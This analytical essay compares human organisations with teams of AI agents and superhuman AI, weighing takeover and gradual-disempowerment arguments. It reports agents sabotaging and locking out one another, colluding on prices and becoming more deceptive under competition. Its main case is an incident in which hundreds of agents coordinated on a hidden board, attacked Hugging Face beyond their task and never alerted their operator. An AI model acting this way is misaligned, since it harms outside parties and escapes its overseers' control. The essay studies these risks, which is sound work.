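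De Marzo and colleagues call a group "misaligned" if it supports the opposite of what it would have chosen from an even split. That definition has little to do with what people want. For example, one of the choices was between cats and dogs. The agents only stated opinions and had no arguments to consider, so the experiment doesn't show whether a majority would persuade them to do something harmful. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites work by Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that the spread of misaligned ideas between agents is currently easy to limit.

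The size of a group can also change what it settles on. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which randomly paired agents each choose one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't, and each agent remembers its last five rounds. The agents aren't told to agree as a group, but they nearly always end up using the same word. To simulate thousands of agents with less computation, the researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities. They did this for four models and eleven pairs of words.

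Playing the game sometimes strengthened a preference the model already had, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a new one. A single copy of GPT-4o had almost no preference between "White" and "African", but groups tended to settle on "African", and larger groups did so more reliably.

| Agents in the group | Chance of settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
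| 1,000 | 100% (rounded) |

Individual copies of Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. *Indirect tipping* (2026) reports a related pattern in groups of 100 to 10,000 agents. When a committed minority is just large enough to overturn the group's usual word, the change follows a more predictable course in larger groups.

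Flint and colleagues stress that they are not measuring misalignment with human values, and neither word is better for anyone. Their result still matters because reliability is part of capability, and these groups became very reliable at producing an outcome that no agent had set out to produce. A safety test with ten agents might also miss what a thousand agents would do.

### Competing for an audience

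Agents can also affect one another as rivals. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news. A model wrote two versions of each, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the more popular version. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version.

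The table shows results for the second method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained model minus 50%, in percentage points. The last two columns show how often GPT-4o, used as a judge, found false or misleading claims.

| | Gain in wins | Deceptive before training | Deceptive after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
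| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour also increased in both models. When El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, the people preferred the trained Llama's version 56% of the time, so the gains in popularity were not limited to the simulated audience.

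But most of the increases were small in absolute terms, and El and Zou's summary makes the trade-off look neater than it was because it pairs a 4.9% gain in votes for Llama with 22.3% more disinformation from Qwen. The models' deception didn't closely follow their success. Qwen became about 40% more deceptive in sales while selling hardly any more, and Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation. Some of the harm may therefore come from retraining itself rather than from what audiences reward.

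The experiment is still useful because it changes how well a model competes, while most of the other experiments change only who it works with. Audience approval is a proxy for a good product or an accurate post, and pursuing it harder usually made the models somewhat less honest. Huber and colleagues found that competition had a similarly small and uneven effect on people.

### What better agents do together

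The models in all these studies are now old. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports tests of newer ones, several of which put different models in the same situation. In one, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without knowing about the others. With every model Anthropic tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work.

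How the conflict ended depended on the model. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out, or didn't end at all. With the more advanced Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, but the Mythos models often locked their rivals out before making peace. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can use force sooner.

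A second test gave groups of four agents a decision such as whom to hire. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts that only one member knew favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The most advanced model was the best at resisting a mistaken consensus in this test, perhaps because its members could offer reasons, not just opinions. De Marzo and colleagues, by contrast, expect conformity to get worse as models improve, because more advanced models follow the majority more closely.

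Good coordination doesn't necessarily help outsiders, though. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and when they couldn't, they matched one another's prices through the public listings. Markets serve customers because sellers compete, and agents that coordinate better might compete less.

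Large groups of agents also acted together against their operators' wishes in July 2026, according to an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Greenblatt (2026) summarises the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

### Larger teams and more capable teams

Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which profit conflicts with ethics. This is a good way to test how a team handles such conflicts, but it can't show how often they arise. A consultancy that mostly plans warehouses might never face one. The tasks were also short and, like the laboratory experiments on people, lacked the courts and reputations that restrain real institutions.

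Using copies of one model makes the comparison fair but the team less like a human institution. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their version of a program. Agents this similar are likely to miss the same problems. If the Soviet Union had staffed its warning stations with copies of one officer, they would probably all have reported the false alarm of 1983 or all have dismissed it.

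The biggest difficulty, as in the experiments on people, is that adding members to a team does not necessarily make it more capable. Anthropic had 45 agents search for security flaws together, and they found 266, compared with 21 for agents working separately. But the team processed about four times as much text and searched more widely. In the parts of the software that both groups searched, they found about as many flaws for the same amount of work.

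Shen and colleagues did vary the size of their software teams. With Opus 4.1, single agents scored about 0.95 on ethics, and teams of two, four and eight scored between about 0.75 and 0.85. Most of the drop came with the move from a single agent to a team, and there was no clear further decline as teams grew. With Opus 4.5, business scores rose and ethics scores fell as the number of agents went from one to eight. This is some evidence that ethics scores fall as teams grow, but it comes from two tasks and very small teams.

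Institutions can also become more capable by getting more skilled members, and here the results are more hopeful. Opus 4.5 was more ethical than Opus 4.1, and Mythos 5 made peace more often than earlier models. But developers usually improve a model's skills and alignment together, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of greater skill. A proper test would make the agents more skilled without changing their alignment training, which only the companies that train the models can easily do.

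## Arguments from institutions to superhuman AI

No superhuman optimiser exists to test, so people often predict how one would behave by analogy with companies and governments. Some think humanity has lived with powerful companies for so long that fears about AI are exaggerated. Others think companies already are the disaster that AI researchers warn about.

### The usual argument, with companies in place of AI

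The researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the usual argument that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or something about as bad. It has three premises:

1. Superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, because such systems are useful to their owners and training may produce them even if nobody intends it.
2. Achieving those goals would probably leave a world about as bad for people as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to specify everything people care about, or how to make an AI system adopt a particular goal. Most goals also give a system a reason to seize resources.
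3. Systems with such goals will probably take control of the future away from people, either suddenly or by gradually gaining power.

Grace then replaces "AI" with "corporation" in the argument. The first premise still holds, because investors want companies that pursue goals. The second holds because a company told only to maximise revenue might serve people for a while and then use its influence to harm them. The third holds because a large company is much better than any individual at gaining money and influence. A few of the supporting reasons don't apply, because companies aren't trained the way neural networks are, but Grace doesn't think the argument depends on them.

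The argument therefore implies that companies will destroy humanity or take control of it. Companies do cause serious problems, but few people expect them to do either. Grace suggests that companies may be safe because they consist of people who can restrain them, or because they are not clever or coherent enough to be more dangerous. If so, anyone arguing that AI is dangerous has to identify what keeps companies safe and show that it doesn't apply to AI. Grace still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but doesn't see why anyone would think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

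The second premise probably holds for companies, since profit leaves out a lot of what people want. The first is weaker than it looks. Grace distinguishes a system that takes every opportunity to advance its goal from one that tends to bring the goal about. A milder AI system of the second kind might run Walmart profitably by planning and forecasting as a good manager does, without ever considering how to manipulate everyone's brains. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff with surprising plans for the company's success, so buyers may prefer milder AI systems too.

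Defenders of the usual argument reply that mild systems are good enough only for easy goals. A system that could reliably prevent all disease would have to find methods nobody has thought of, and some of those methods might involve gaining resources or deceiving people. Competition also makes easy goals harder, as when a party has to win an election against an opponent that uses powerful AI. These points are good reasons to expect demand for more inventive systems, but they don't show that the methods those systems find would be harmful, since a new way to develop a vaccine, for example, need not involve taking over a government.

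Their answer on the third premise is stronger. A company employs a small fraction of humanity, its staff only partly agree with one another, and coordinating them gets harder as it grows. It has no obvious way to become more powerful than everyone else combined. Developers, however, can keep making AI systems more capable, so even if the first superhuman system can't take over, a later one might. This is the kind of difference Grace asked for. But people will also get better at controlling AI, and may use some AI systems to restrain others, so the capability needed to take over will rise too.

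Grace's choice of companies as the example is also open to criticism. Governments are much more powerful, and they would not let a company keep nuclear weapons. They have built arsenals that could kill billions of people, and some have killed millions of their own subjects. It would be misleading to judge whether large organisations are safe by looking at companies and leaving out governments.

The example of governments makes the usual argument's conclusion seem less absurd, but doesn't prove it. No government has ruled everyone or lasted forever. The danger from nuclear weapons also comes mainly from rivalry between states, whereas the argument about AI concerns systems whose own goals are bad for people.

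### Go, chess and aircraft

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that companies are poor models of superintelligence. He makes the case in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment. If a company the size of Microsoft had tried to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have found the best player among its staff, but thousands of colleagues would not have made that player much better, so it would have lost to the world champion. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won an internet chess game against tens of thousands of people who voted on each move.

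Designing an aircraft is different because many engineers can work on different parts at once. Boeing's best airliner is far better than anything one of its engineers could design alone. Yudkowsky thinks that corporate strategy is more like Go, and that companies are usually worse at it than their smartest employee. Few companies even use internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on questions such as whether a project will finish on time. This may be because the results would embarrass overconfident managers.

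A simple model shows how little it can help to add people to a task they cannot divide. Suppose each person suggests one plan, plan quality follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and the company always picks the best plan.

| People suggesting plans | Average quality of the best plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 123 |
| 100 | 138 |
| 1,000 | 149 |
| 10,000 | 158 |

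A thousand people do much better than one, but going from 100 people to 10,000 adds only 20 points. Real companies gain less because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and managers have to recognise the best one. In 2016 the AI system AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a professional commentator took for a mistake, and it helped AlphaGo win. A committee of Go players would probably have rejected that move even if one of them had suggested it.

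Teams of AI agents have a similar weakness. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, tested 180 ways of setting up AI agents. Working together greatly improved results on tasks that agents could do in parallel but worsened them on tasks where each step depended on the last. The weakness therefore belongs to teams in general. But AI developers can instead build a single more capable system, while a company can't make its employees' brains more capable.

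### Steering without a plan

Yudkowsky may underestimate companies because his comparison is mainly about how well they plan. Companies also pursue their goals by trying many things and keeping whatever works. Suppose half of a gym chain's revenue comes from members who have stopped going. Managers reward staff for spending less time on the phone and for keeping cancellations low. Someone adds a recorded menu, others rearrange it, and the company reverses any change that leads more people to cancel. After a few years, members who want to leave must get through a long, confusing phone menu that nobody designed.

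A sceptic can reply that a ruthless manager could have designed the maze, and that many companies do deceive customers deliberately. But a manager has to guess which tricks will work, and some drive customers away. Testing can find effective tricks even if nobody understands why they work. This makes companies good at growing, but not necessarily at achieving other goals. A gym chain that used testing to reduce heart disease would have to wait years for each result.

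Companies are quite a good model for AI in this respect. Developers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting it in whatever way improves its score, so it can acquire harmful behaviour that nobody chose, much as the gym acquired its phone menu. The example works even if companies aren't superintelligent and nobody at the gym wanted to harm its members.

### Members who refuse

A tobacco company may disregard its customers' lives, but Yudkowsky points out that it still consists of people who would object to a plan that killed everyone, including themselves. In AI safety, the usual example of a system that would carry out such a plan is a *paperclip maximiser*, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because it values only how many there are. Employees' self-interest helps to explain why even very harmful companies stop short of total disaster. It protects outsiders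 less, since executives can sell cigarettes without smoking them.

AI agents also sometimes refuse to do harm, but an incident in July 2026 suggests that this check can be weak. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a very hard cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them made contact through a hidden message board, where they shared over 70,000 messages and files and set up a hierarchy. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many recognised that hacking a real company had nothing to do with their assignment, but most of those carried on.

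Some agents did hold back. One refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks", though it kept using its unauthorised access. Another considered contacting a real person but dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it. Investigators found only a handful of agents that considered alerting OpenAI, and none that did so.

If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of alerting the company, the chance that none would do so would be about 1 in 170,000. So either each agent's chance was much lower than 1%, or the agents' decisions were closely linked. Both are plausible when many agents run on the same few models and read one another's messages. A large human conspiracy is hard to keep secret partly because its members have different consciences, friends and fears.

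Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, offer a partial explanation for such behaviour. Language models learn from human writing, which contains a lot of cooperation but also blackmail, unequal treaties and other forms of coercion. Training on human feedback makes helpful behaviour more common but doesn't remove coercive behaviour, which can reappear when a model is under pressure. On this view, the agents resemble humans in some ways but lack a human employee's personal stake in the outcome.

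The loss of human members therefore makes AI more dangerous overall. But the similarity of copies could also help. In the UNICEF market, one person's refusal achieved little because somebody else would make the trade. If developers could train a model to refuse reliably, every copy would refuse and none would take another's place. The July incident shows that developers could not yet rely on this.

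### Members who disagree

Even staff with no moral objections have interests that differ from their company's. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, most of the benefit would go to shareholders, while the people who arranged it would risk prison. Arbital uses this example to explain why companies do not pursue profit by every possible means. Similarly, military coups often fail because plotters who are willing to betray their government have trouble trusting each other.

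AI agents have no careers or families to protect, and some of those in the July incident gave up their own chances of success for the group. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes one that wrote "We should obey collective" in its reasoning. The agent tried to delay, but then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail its own task. Agents close to running out of computing time were especially likely to be asked to do this. A company could rarely persuade an employee to make a comparable sacrifice.

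But AI agents do not always work together this well. In Anthropic's experiments described earlier, copies of the same model sabotaged one another's work. A commentary on that study, *Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, says that agents don't treat other agents as peers with goals of their own and have no clear hierarchy. OpenAI's agents treated each other as peers and formed a clear hierarchy, although nobody had asked them to. Coordination seems to depend a lot on the model and the situation.

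AI agents will probably get better at coordinating, because developers want them to. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that teams of agents will become more common as agents take on longer tasks, since working in parallel saves more time on those tasks. Developers now often coordinate agents by giving each one a fixed role.

Better coordination helps people when the team's goals are good, as when departments cooperate in an honest ministry, but when the goals are bad, coordination removes quarrels that would limit the harm. Developers cannot yet ensure that a model's goals are good, so less disagreement probably makes AI more dangerous for now.

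### Rivals of equal strength

A company is also restrained by other companies, governments and public opinion, all of which involve people as clever as its own. The East India Company shows what can happen when these restraints are weak. It began as a trading firm, but by 1803 it had about 200,000 soldiers and was taking control of much of India. Britain ended its rule in 1858, after a rebellion. Grace's argument would have been less reassuring in Bengal in 1800, where a company had taken over.

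AI systems in late 2026 still face strong rivals. Several companies sell competing models, and governments control police, armies and electricity supplies. AI systems also lack many things that help people gain power. Grace notes that they don't own property or vote, and that the money from their work goes to their owners. She doubts that intelligence alone can make up for these disadvantages, since elephants are cleverer than gnats but do not rule them. Her example is a useful warning against assuming that intelligence can overcome any obstacle, but it is limited because elephants and gnats don't compete for control.

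Yudkowsky expects the balance between rivals to break down if AI begins to improve itself quickly. If one developer were two months ahead of the next, and its AI could do research a hundred times as fast as people, it could do more than 16 years of human-paced work in those two months. Much of that work would still have to wait for chips, factories and laboratory experiments, so the real lead would be smaller. Even so, a two-month lead, which hardly matters between drug companies, could become decisive.

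It also matters whom the rivals serve. If several AI systems are equally strong but none cares about people, they may stop one another from taking over without protecting anyone else. They could also collude at people's expense, as the pricing agents in Anthropic's experiment did when they could talk privately. In July, OpenAI's agents did little to restrain one another. One reasoned that attacking outside systems went beyond its task, but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

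For now, AI systems share this safeguard with companies, and it makes them safer than a lone superintelligence would be. Whether it lasts depends on how large a lead one developer could gain and whether people can keep enough of the rivals on their side.

### The speed of the slowest member

Adding staff lets an organisation do more work at once, but it doesn't make any member think faster. A tax office with ten thousand clerks can process millions of returns in a month, but it may still take weeks to answer one letter. Arbital concludes that companies have no basic speed advantage over their employees. This gives regulators a chance to respond, even though they often take years.

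AI removes much of that protection. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a team of 1,000 agents took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check, compared with 11 days for an earlier research version of Claude. Customers can also pay twice the usual price to make the new model write up to 2.5 times as fast, an increase that employers cannot buy from human employees.

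Human supervisors can't read everything such agents do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automatic monitor checked every action before it happened. It examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked more than 20,000, or about one in 47,000. A second automatic system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further checks, and about 50 of those records reached a human.

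These figures show that oversight can keep up with AI only if machines do most of it, though not how many harmful actions the monitors missed. People then have to trust the machines doing the oversight. The outside investigators of the July incident relied heavily on one of the models that had taken part in the hacking, because reading the records by hand would have taken too long. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but were not confident they would have noticed any.

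Sornette and colleagues argue that slow institutions have given societies a margin for error, and that advanced AI would remove it by speeding up events. They don't measure this margin, and slowness can also be harmful, as when Congress took decades to limit air pollution. But people need time to notice a mistake before they can correct it. AI's greater speed therefore makes it more dangerous than institutions, unless people also find much faster ways to correct it.

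### Copying a good employee

A company can copy its procedures, but if it wants a second engineer as good as its best one, it has to find and train another person. Grace uses a related point, that most of people's power comes from sharing knowledge and working together, to argue that a somewhat superhuman AI system would be less powerful than many people imagine. For example, a genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean.

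Grace gives the Manhattan Project as an example. It took about a hundred thousand people several years to build the atomic bomb. Recruiting the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann did not make the work quick, and a single AI system slightly cleverer than him would not have either. She concludes that an AI system could match a society's achievements only if it were on the scale of a society.

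Copying is the most direct way to reach that scale. Once developers have trained a model, they can run as many copies as their computers allow, without recruiting anyone. AISafety.info observed that no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute. A thousand AI agents can't either, but Mediasat reports that Claude Fable 5.2 directed more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. The prototype runs on a laptop and includes a login screen and a windowed interface.

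But adding copies doesn't quickly produce every kind of ability. Agents can work on many parts of an operating system at once, as they can when designing an aircraft but not when playing Go. Kim and Liu's results suggest that extra copies may get in the way when each step depends on the previous one. Copies also can't remove the limits of physical work, such as the time needed to run experiments for a new drug, however many agents analyse the results.

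Copying an AI has some safety benefits, because a tester who finds a fault in one copy has found it in all of them, and a developer can correct them together. A company that dismisses one dishonest manager, by contrast, may have others. But a fault that testers miss is also present in every copy, and thousands of copies may act on it at once. Copying greatly increases capability, and its effect on alignment depends on how good the tests are.

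### Redesigning the mind itself

Companies can reorganise their departments but cannot redesign the human brain. Arbital notes that companies' attempts at self-improvement often produce more bureaucracy instead of better executives. This probably explains much of why companies have grown gradually. The people who run a company today have far better tools than those who ran the East India Company, but much the same mental abilities.

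AI is already helping to redesign AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI systems try to reproduce research results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale within fifteen months. In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing figures on its own research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task after a general instruction, while a person supervised.

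Mint also reports that AI led or worked closely with people on more than 90% of this research, but did not work fully on its own in any area. These are Anthropic's figures about itself, and AI could lead a quarter of the work without making research a quarter faster. The remaining human steps may also be the slowest. If AI instantly did the work that takes up half of a project's time and the rest stayed the same, the project would finish only twice as fast.

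Grace makes a similar point about runaway self-improvement. Technology has long helped people make better technology, fast enough to transform the world but slowly enough for people to live through it. Identifying a feedback loop therefore doesn't show that AI will improve itself explosively, because the result depends on how fast the loop runs. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months suggests that the AI loop is speeding up, but doesn't show how far it will go.

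Redesigning AI could make it safer if the systems that improve AI also improve its alignment. In a sample week in July, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its computing power for AI research to safety. Within the portion used for research led by AI, about 12% went to safety. But redesign also threatens the other safeguards, because a new model may be faster, better coordinated or less likely to refuse. People may also have only months to learn how a new model behaves in groups, compared with the thousands of years they have had to learn how other people do.

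### Are companies the real danger?

Some people accept that companies resemble misaligned superintelligences and conclude that we should worry about companies first. Companies have already sold dangerous drugs, hidden what they knew about their products and polluted the air, whereas nobody has yet observed a superhuman AI system. Companies are also building AI, and a developer that puts profit above safety could cause the disaster that AI researchers fear. Stronger laws on companies would help with both problems.

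But these facts do not show that companies are the greater danger. Arbital compares the argument to changing the subject, because someone who says companies are the real danger still has to show that superintelligence would be harmless or is very unlikely. This standard is a little too strict, since people with limited time may reasonably choose to work on a problem that certainly exists and that they know how to reduce. They still need to compare the size and likelihood of the harm that companies and superintelligence could do, which they can't estimate from a resemblance between the two.

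For example, suppose companies' pollution will kill 100,000 people a year for the next 20 years in a country of 330 million, or 2 million people in total. A 1% chance that AI kills the whole population during the same period amounts to 3.3 million expected deaths, but a 0.5% chance amounts to only 1.65 million. Which risk is larger therefore depends on an estimate that no fact about companies can settle. The ranking could change again if one problem turned out to be much cheaper to reduce.

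Calling companies "superintelligences" also encourages people to apply what they know about companies to AI. Some then argue that since companies have made people richer without killing everyone, superintelligent AI will do the same. Yudkowsky objects that giving AI and companies the same name doesn't make AI as safe as companies. The same objection applies to critics of capitalism who use the word to make an ordinary company sound as dangerous as an AI that could outthink all of humanity.

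If companies pursue profit with too little regard for people, this is a reason to worry more about AI, because a company with superhuman AI could pursue profit much more effectively. The gym in the earlier example would no longer need years of trial and error to find out how to keep its members from leaving.

### What an analogy can establish

Companies have not destroyed humanity, so they are a counterexample to the claim that any powerful system with imperfect goals will soon do so. Their record is less useful for deciding between more careful claims, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose we start by giving three views the same probability, then ask how likely humanity was to survive its companies until now under each view. The chances in the third column are invented for illustration.

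| Powerful systems with imperfect goals are | Probability before looking at companies | Chance of surviving companies so far | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| catastrophic in general | 33% | 10% | 5% |
| catastrophic only without human restraints | 33% | 90% | 47% |
| never catastrophic | 33% | 90% | 47% |

The record counts heavily against the claim that such systems are always catastrophic. But it can't help us choose between the other two views, because on both views we should expect companies, which have human restraints, to leave humanity alive. Studying more companies of the same kind would not help either, and we would need evidence from systems that lack some of those restraints.

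The analogy is also useful for deciding what to test. Human organisations can do harm that few of their members planned, and rivals or conscientious members can sometimes prevent it. Researchers can remove safeguards like these from teams of AI agents one at a time, for instance by comparing a team of copies with a team of different models, or a fast team with one that must wait for human approval. The July incident was an uncontrolled version of such a test. The AI agents worked quickly, while the companies and governments around them were still much stronger. The agents did real damage, but people could still investigate and respond.

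## Forecasts of institutions that no longer need people

In July 2026, people still ran the companies and governments that had to deal with OpenAI's agents. Kulveit and colleagues ask what would happen if AI gradually took over the work inside those institutions. They call the result *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even though no AI system rebels and each one does roughly what its owner asks.

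### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that today's institutions are "fairly aligned". People maintain some of this alignment explicitly, through votes, strikes and boycotts. The rest is implicit and comes from institutions' need for human labour and thought. They think this implicit alignment matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen an institution run without human labour and thought. If AI supplies both more cheaply, institutions lose a major reason to serve people. Explicit alignment weakens too, since a strike puts little pressure on a company that can switch to AI workers. And if an institution already profits from harming people, for instance by selling something addictive, AI will help it do so more effectively.

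Companies need people both as workers and as customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and most consumers get their money by working. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut its rivals, which then have to do the same. People who see this coming have less reason to spend years in training, so there are fewer skilled workers to compete with the machines. Wages might rise before they fall, so a decade of rising wages would not be evidence against the forecast. In a graph that Kulveit and colleagues adapted from economic simulations, wages grow early on and collapse before automation is complete.

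Culture has a cruder safeguard: ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruins its believers tends to disappear with them. This safeguard would weaken if AI systems produced, recommended and consumed most cultural content. Kulveit and colleagues give an example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed an emotional and sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. News stories and posts about Sydney ended up in the training data of later models, and some models, even from other companies, will imitate it after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it shows that a cultural pattern can persist partly because machines reproduce it easily.

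States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that taxes AI companies instead of workers has less reason to pay for schools, much like a government funded by oil. Police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats the families its soldiers come from risks a coup. Automated police and soldiers would remove both of these checks on governments. AI could also draft and interpret laws so complicated that citizens would need an AI system's help to understand their rights.

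Kulveit and colleagues expect these systems to make one another's problems worse, rather than correct them as we might hope a government would by regulating a market. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can buy what they want again, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. The AI companies can also spend part of their profits on lobbying and advertising against the tax.

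Disempowerment is worse if people become poorer as well as less influential. In *relative* disempowerment, people stay comfortable while their share of the economy shrinks. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. If the economy grows tenfold while people's share of its income falls from 100% to 20%, they become twice as rich, but somebody or something else directs the other four-fifths of the economy. Measures of living standards would not show this loss of influence. If people's share falls to 5% instead, they have half as much as before.

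### The intelligence curse

In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a forecast similar to that of Kulveit and colleagues, but focus on the motives of those in charge rather than the drift of whole systems. They argue that powerful organisations invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten an organisation's hold on power. AI that can do everyone's job removes the first reason. Parents might still want human teachers for their children, for example, but a government would get no financial return from paying for schools, which would give a finance minister a reason to cut the budget.

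They expect this curse to be stronger than the one that afflicts some oil states, because oil runs out and people have to extract it. They suggest that the curse will have begun if AI companies come to provide a share of government revenue similar to what oil provides in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (75%). In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country.

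Drago and Laine's own examples show that resource income doesn't determine how a government behaves. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received just over $8,000 of resource income per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Both had been desperately poor in the 1970s, when the same autocrats already ruled them. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute generous welfare in states such as Oman to rulers' fear of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that such rulers can always return to repression, and that AI surveillance and armed drones could end the threat of revolt.

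Norway did even better. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, so spending 3% of it a year provides about $9,000 each. But Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and Drago and Laine doubt that many countries could copy it. The record of oil states as a whole supports a weaker version of the curse they describe, since oil has often left people with less say in government but better health and higher incomes.

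### Does usefulness protect people?

Both forecasts rest on the inference that institutions stayed aligned because they needed people. It is hard to dispute that institutions have always needed people, but this can't establish that the need kept them aligned, because a need they all share can't explain why some served people well and others didn't. Comparing groups whose labour mattered to different degrees helps test the inference.

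| | Fared fairly well | Fared terribly |
|---|---|---|
| Those in power needed their labour | English labourers after the Black Death | enslaved people in the American South |
| Those in power did not need their labour | pensioners in rich democracies | disabled people in Nazi Germany |

Being useful to those in power seems to protect people only if they can refuse to work or move elsewhere. In 1860 the American South held nearly four million people in slavery. The cotton they grew made up more than half of US exports, but they were not free to leave. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population and made labour scarce across the continent. English labourers used the scarcity to demand higher pay, and serfdom gradually died out in England. In much of eastern Europe, landlords later responded to scarce labour by tying peasants to the land.

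Pensioners show that people can do well without working. Public pensions are the main reason that poverty among Americans over 65 fell from about 35% in 1959 to about 10% today. Pensioners also vote in large numbers. But they used to work, and younger voters support pensions partly because they expect to retire themselves. People with severe disabilities who will never have a job are a harder test of whether societies will support people who don't work. Many democracies support them for life, but the Nazi government murdered roughly 250,000 disabled people after printing propaganda about what their care cost taxpayers.

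Doing useful work doesn't guarantee people good treatment, and votes, law and ordinary decency can protect people who do no work, such as pensioners. But every pensioner lives in a country that depends on somebody's work, so we can't learn from these cases how long votes and decency would last if nobody's work mattered.

A rival explanation is that rulers gave people rights because they feared an uprising. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) cites research by Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen, who found that European governments between 1820 and 1938 tended to extend the vote when the threat of revolution was high. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the socialist party whose supporters he was trying to win over. If fear mattered most, people could lose their jobs and keep much of their influence until governments automated their police and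 armies, so a fall in the number of human soldiers would be a better warning sign than job losses in civilian work such as accounting.

Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, model what a government would do about that threat. A worker who stays at home earns a wage w. A worker who joins a revolt gives up the wage, pays a cost c, and gains b if the revolt succeeds. Joining is therefore worthwhile if the chance of success is greater than

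(w + c) / b

The gain b rises with the income of capital owners, and automation shifts income from wages to capital. In an invented example where w is 4, c is 1 and b is 10, workers need a 50% chance of success before they revolt. If automation lowers w to 3 and raises b to 20, they need only a 20% chance. Each company ignores this danger when it automates, because a revolt would threaten all capital owners, not just that company.

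A government that represents the owners can slow automation down, share income with workers or repress them. In the model, repression costs a fixed share of output, while buying workers off costs more as automation advances. Repression therefore becomes cheaper at some point, unless it is very expensive or the threat of revolt is very weak. In an extension that starts with a democracy, the owners eventually support a coup.

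The harsh result depends partly on the assumption that the government cares only about owners. Real governments have varied. Acemoglu and colleagues note that Mexico repressed miners who feared that machines would replace them, while American authorities responded to coal strikes in 1902 and 1943 by finding ways to compensate the workers. The Roman emperor Vespasian reportedly rewarded an engineer for a labour-saving way to move columns but refused to use it, so that the poor could keep earning their food.

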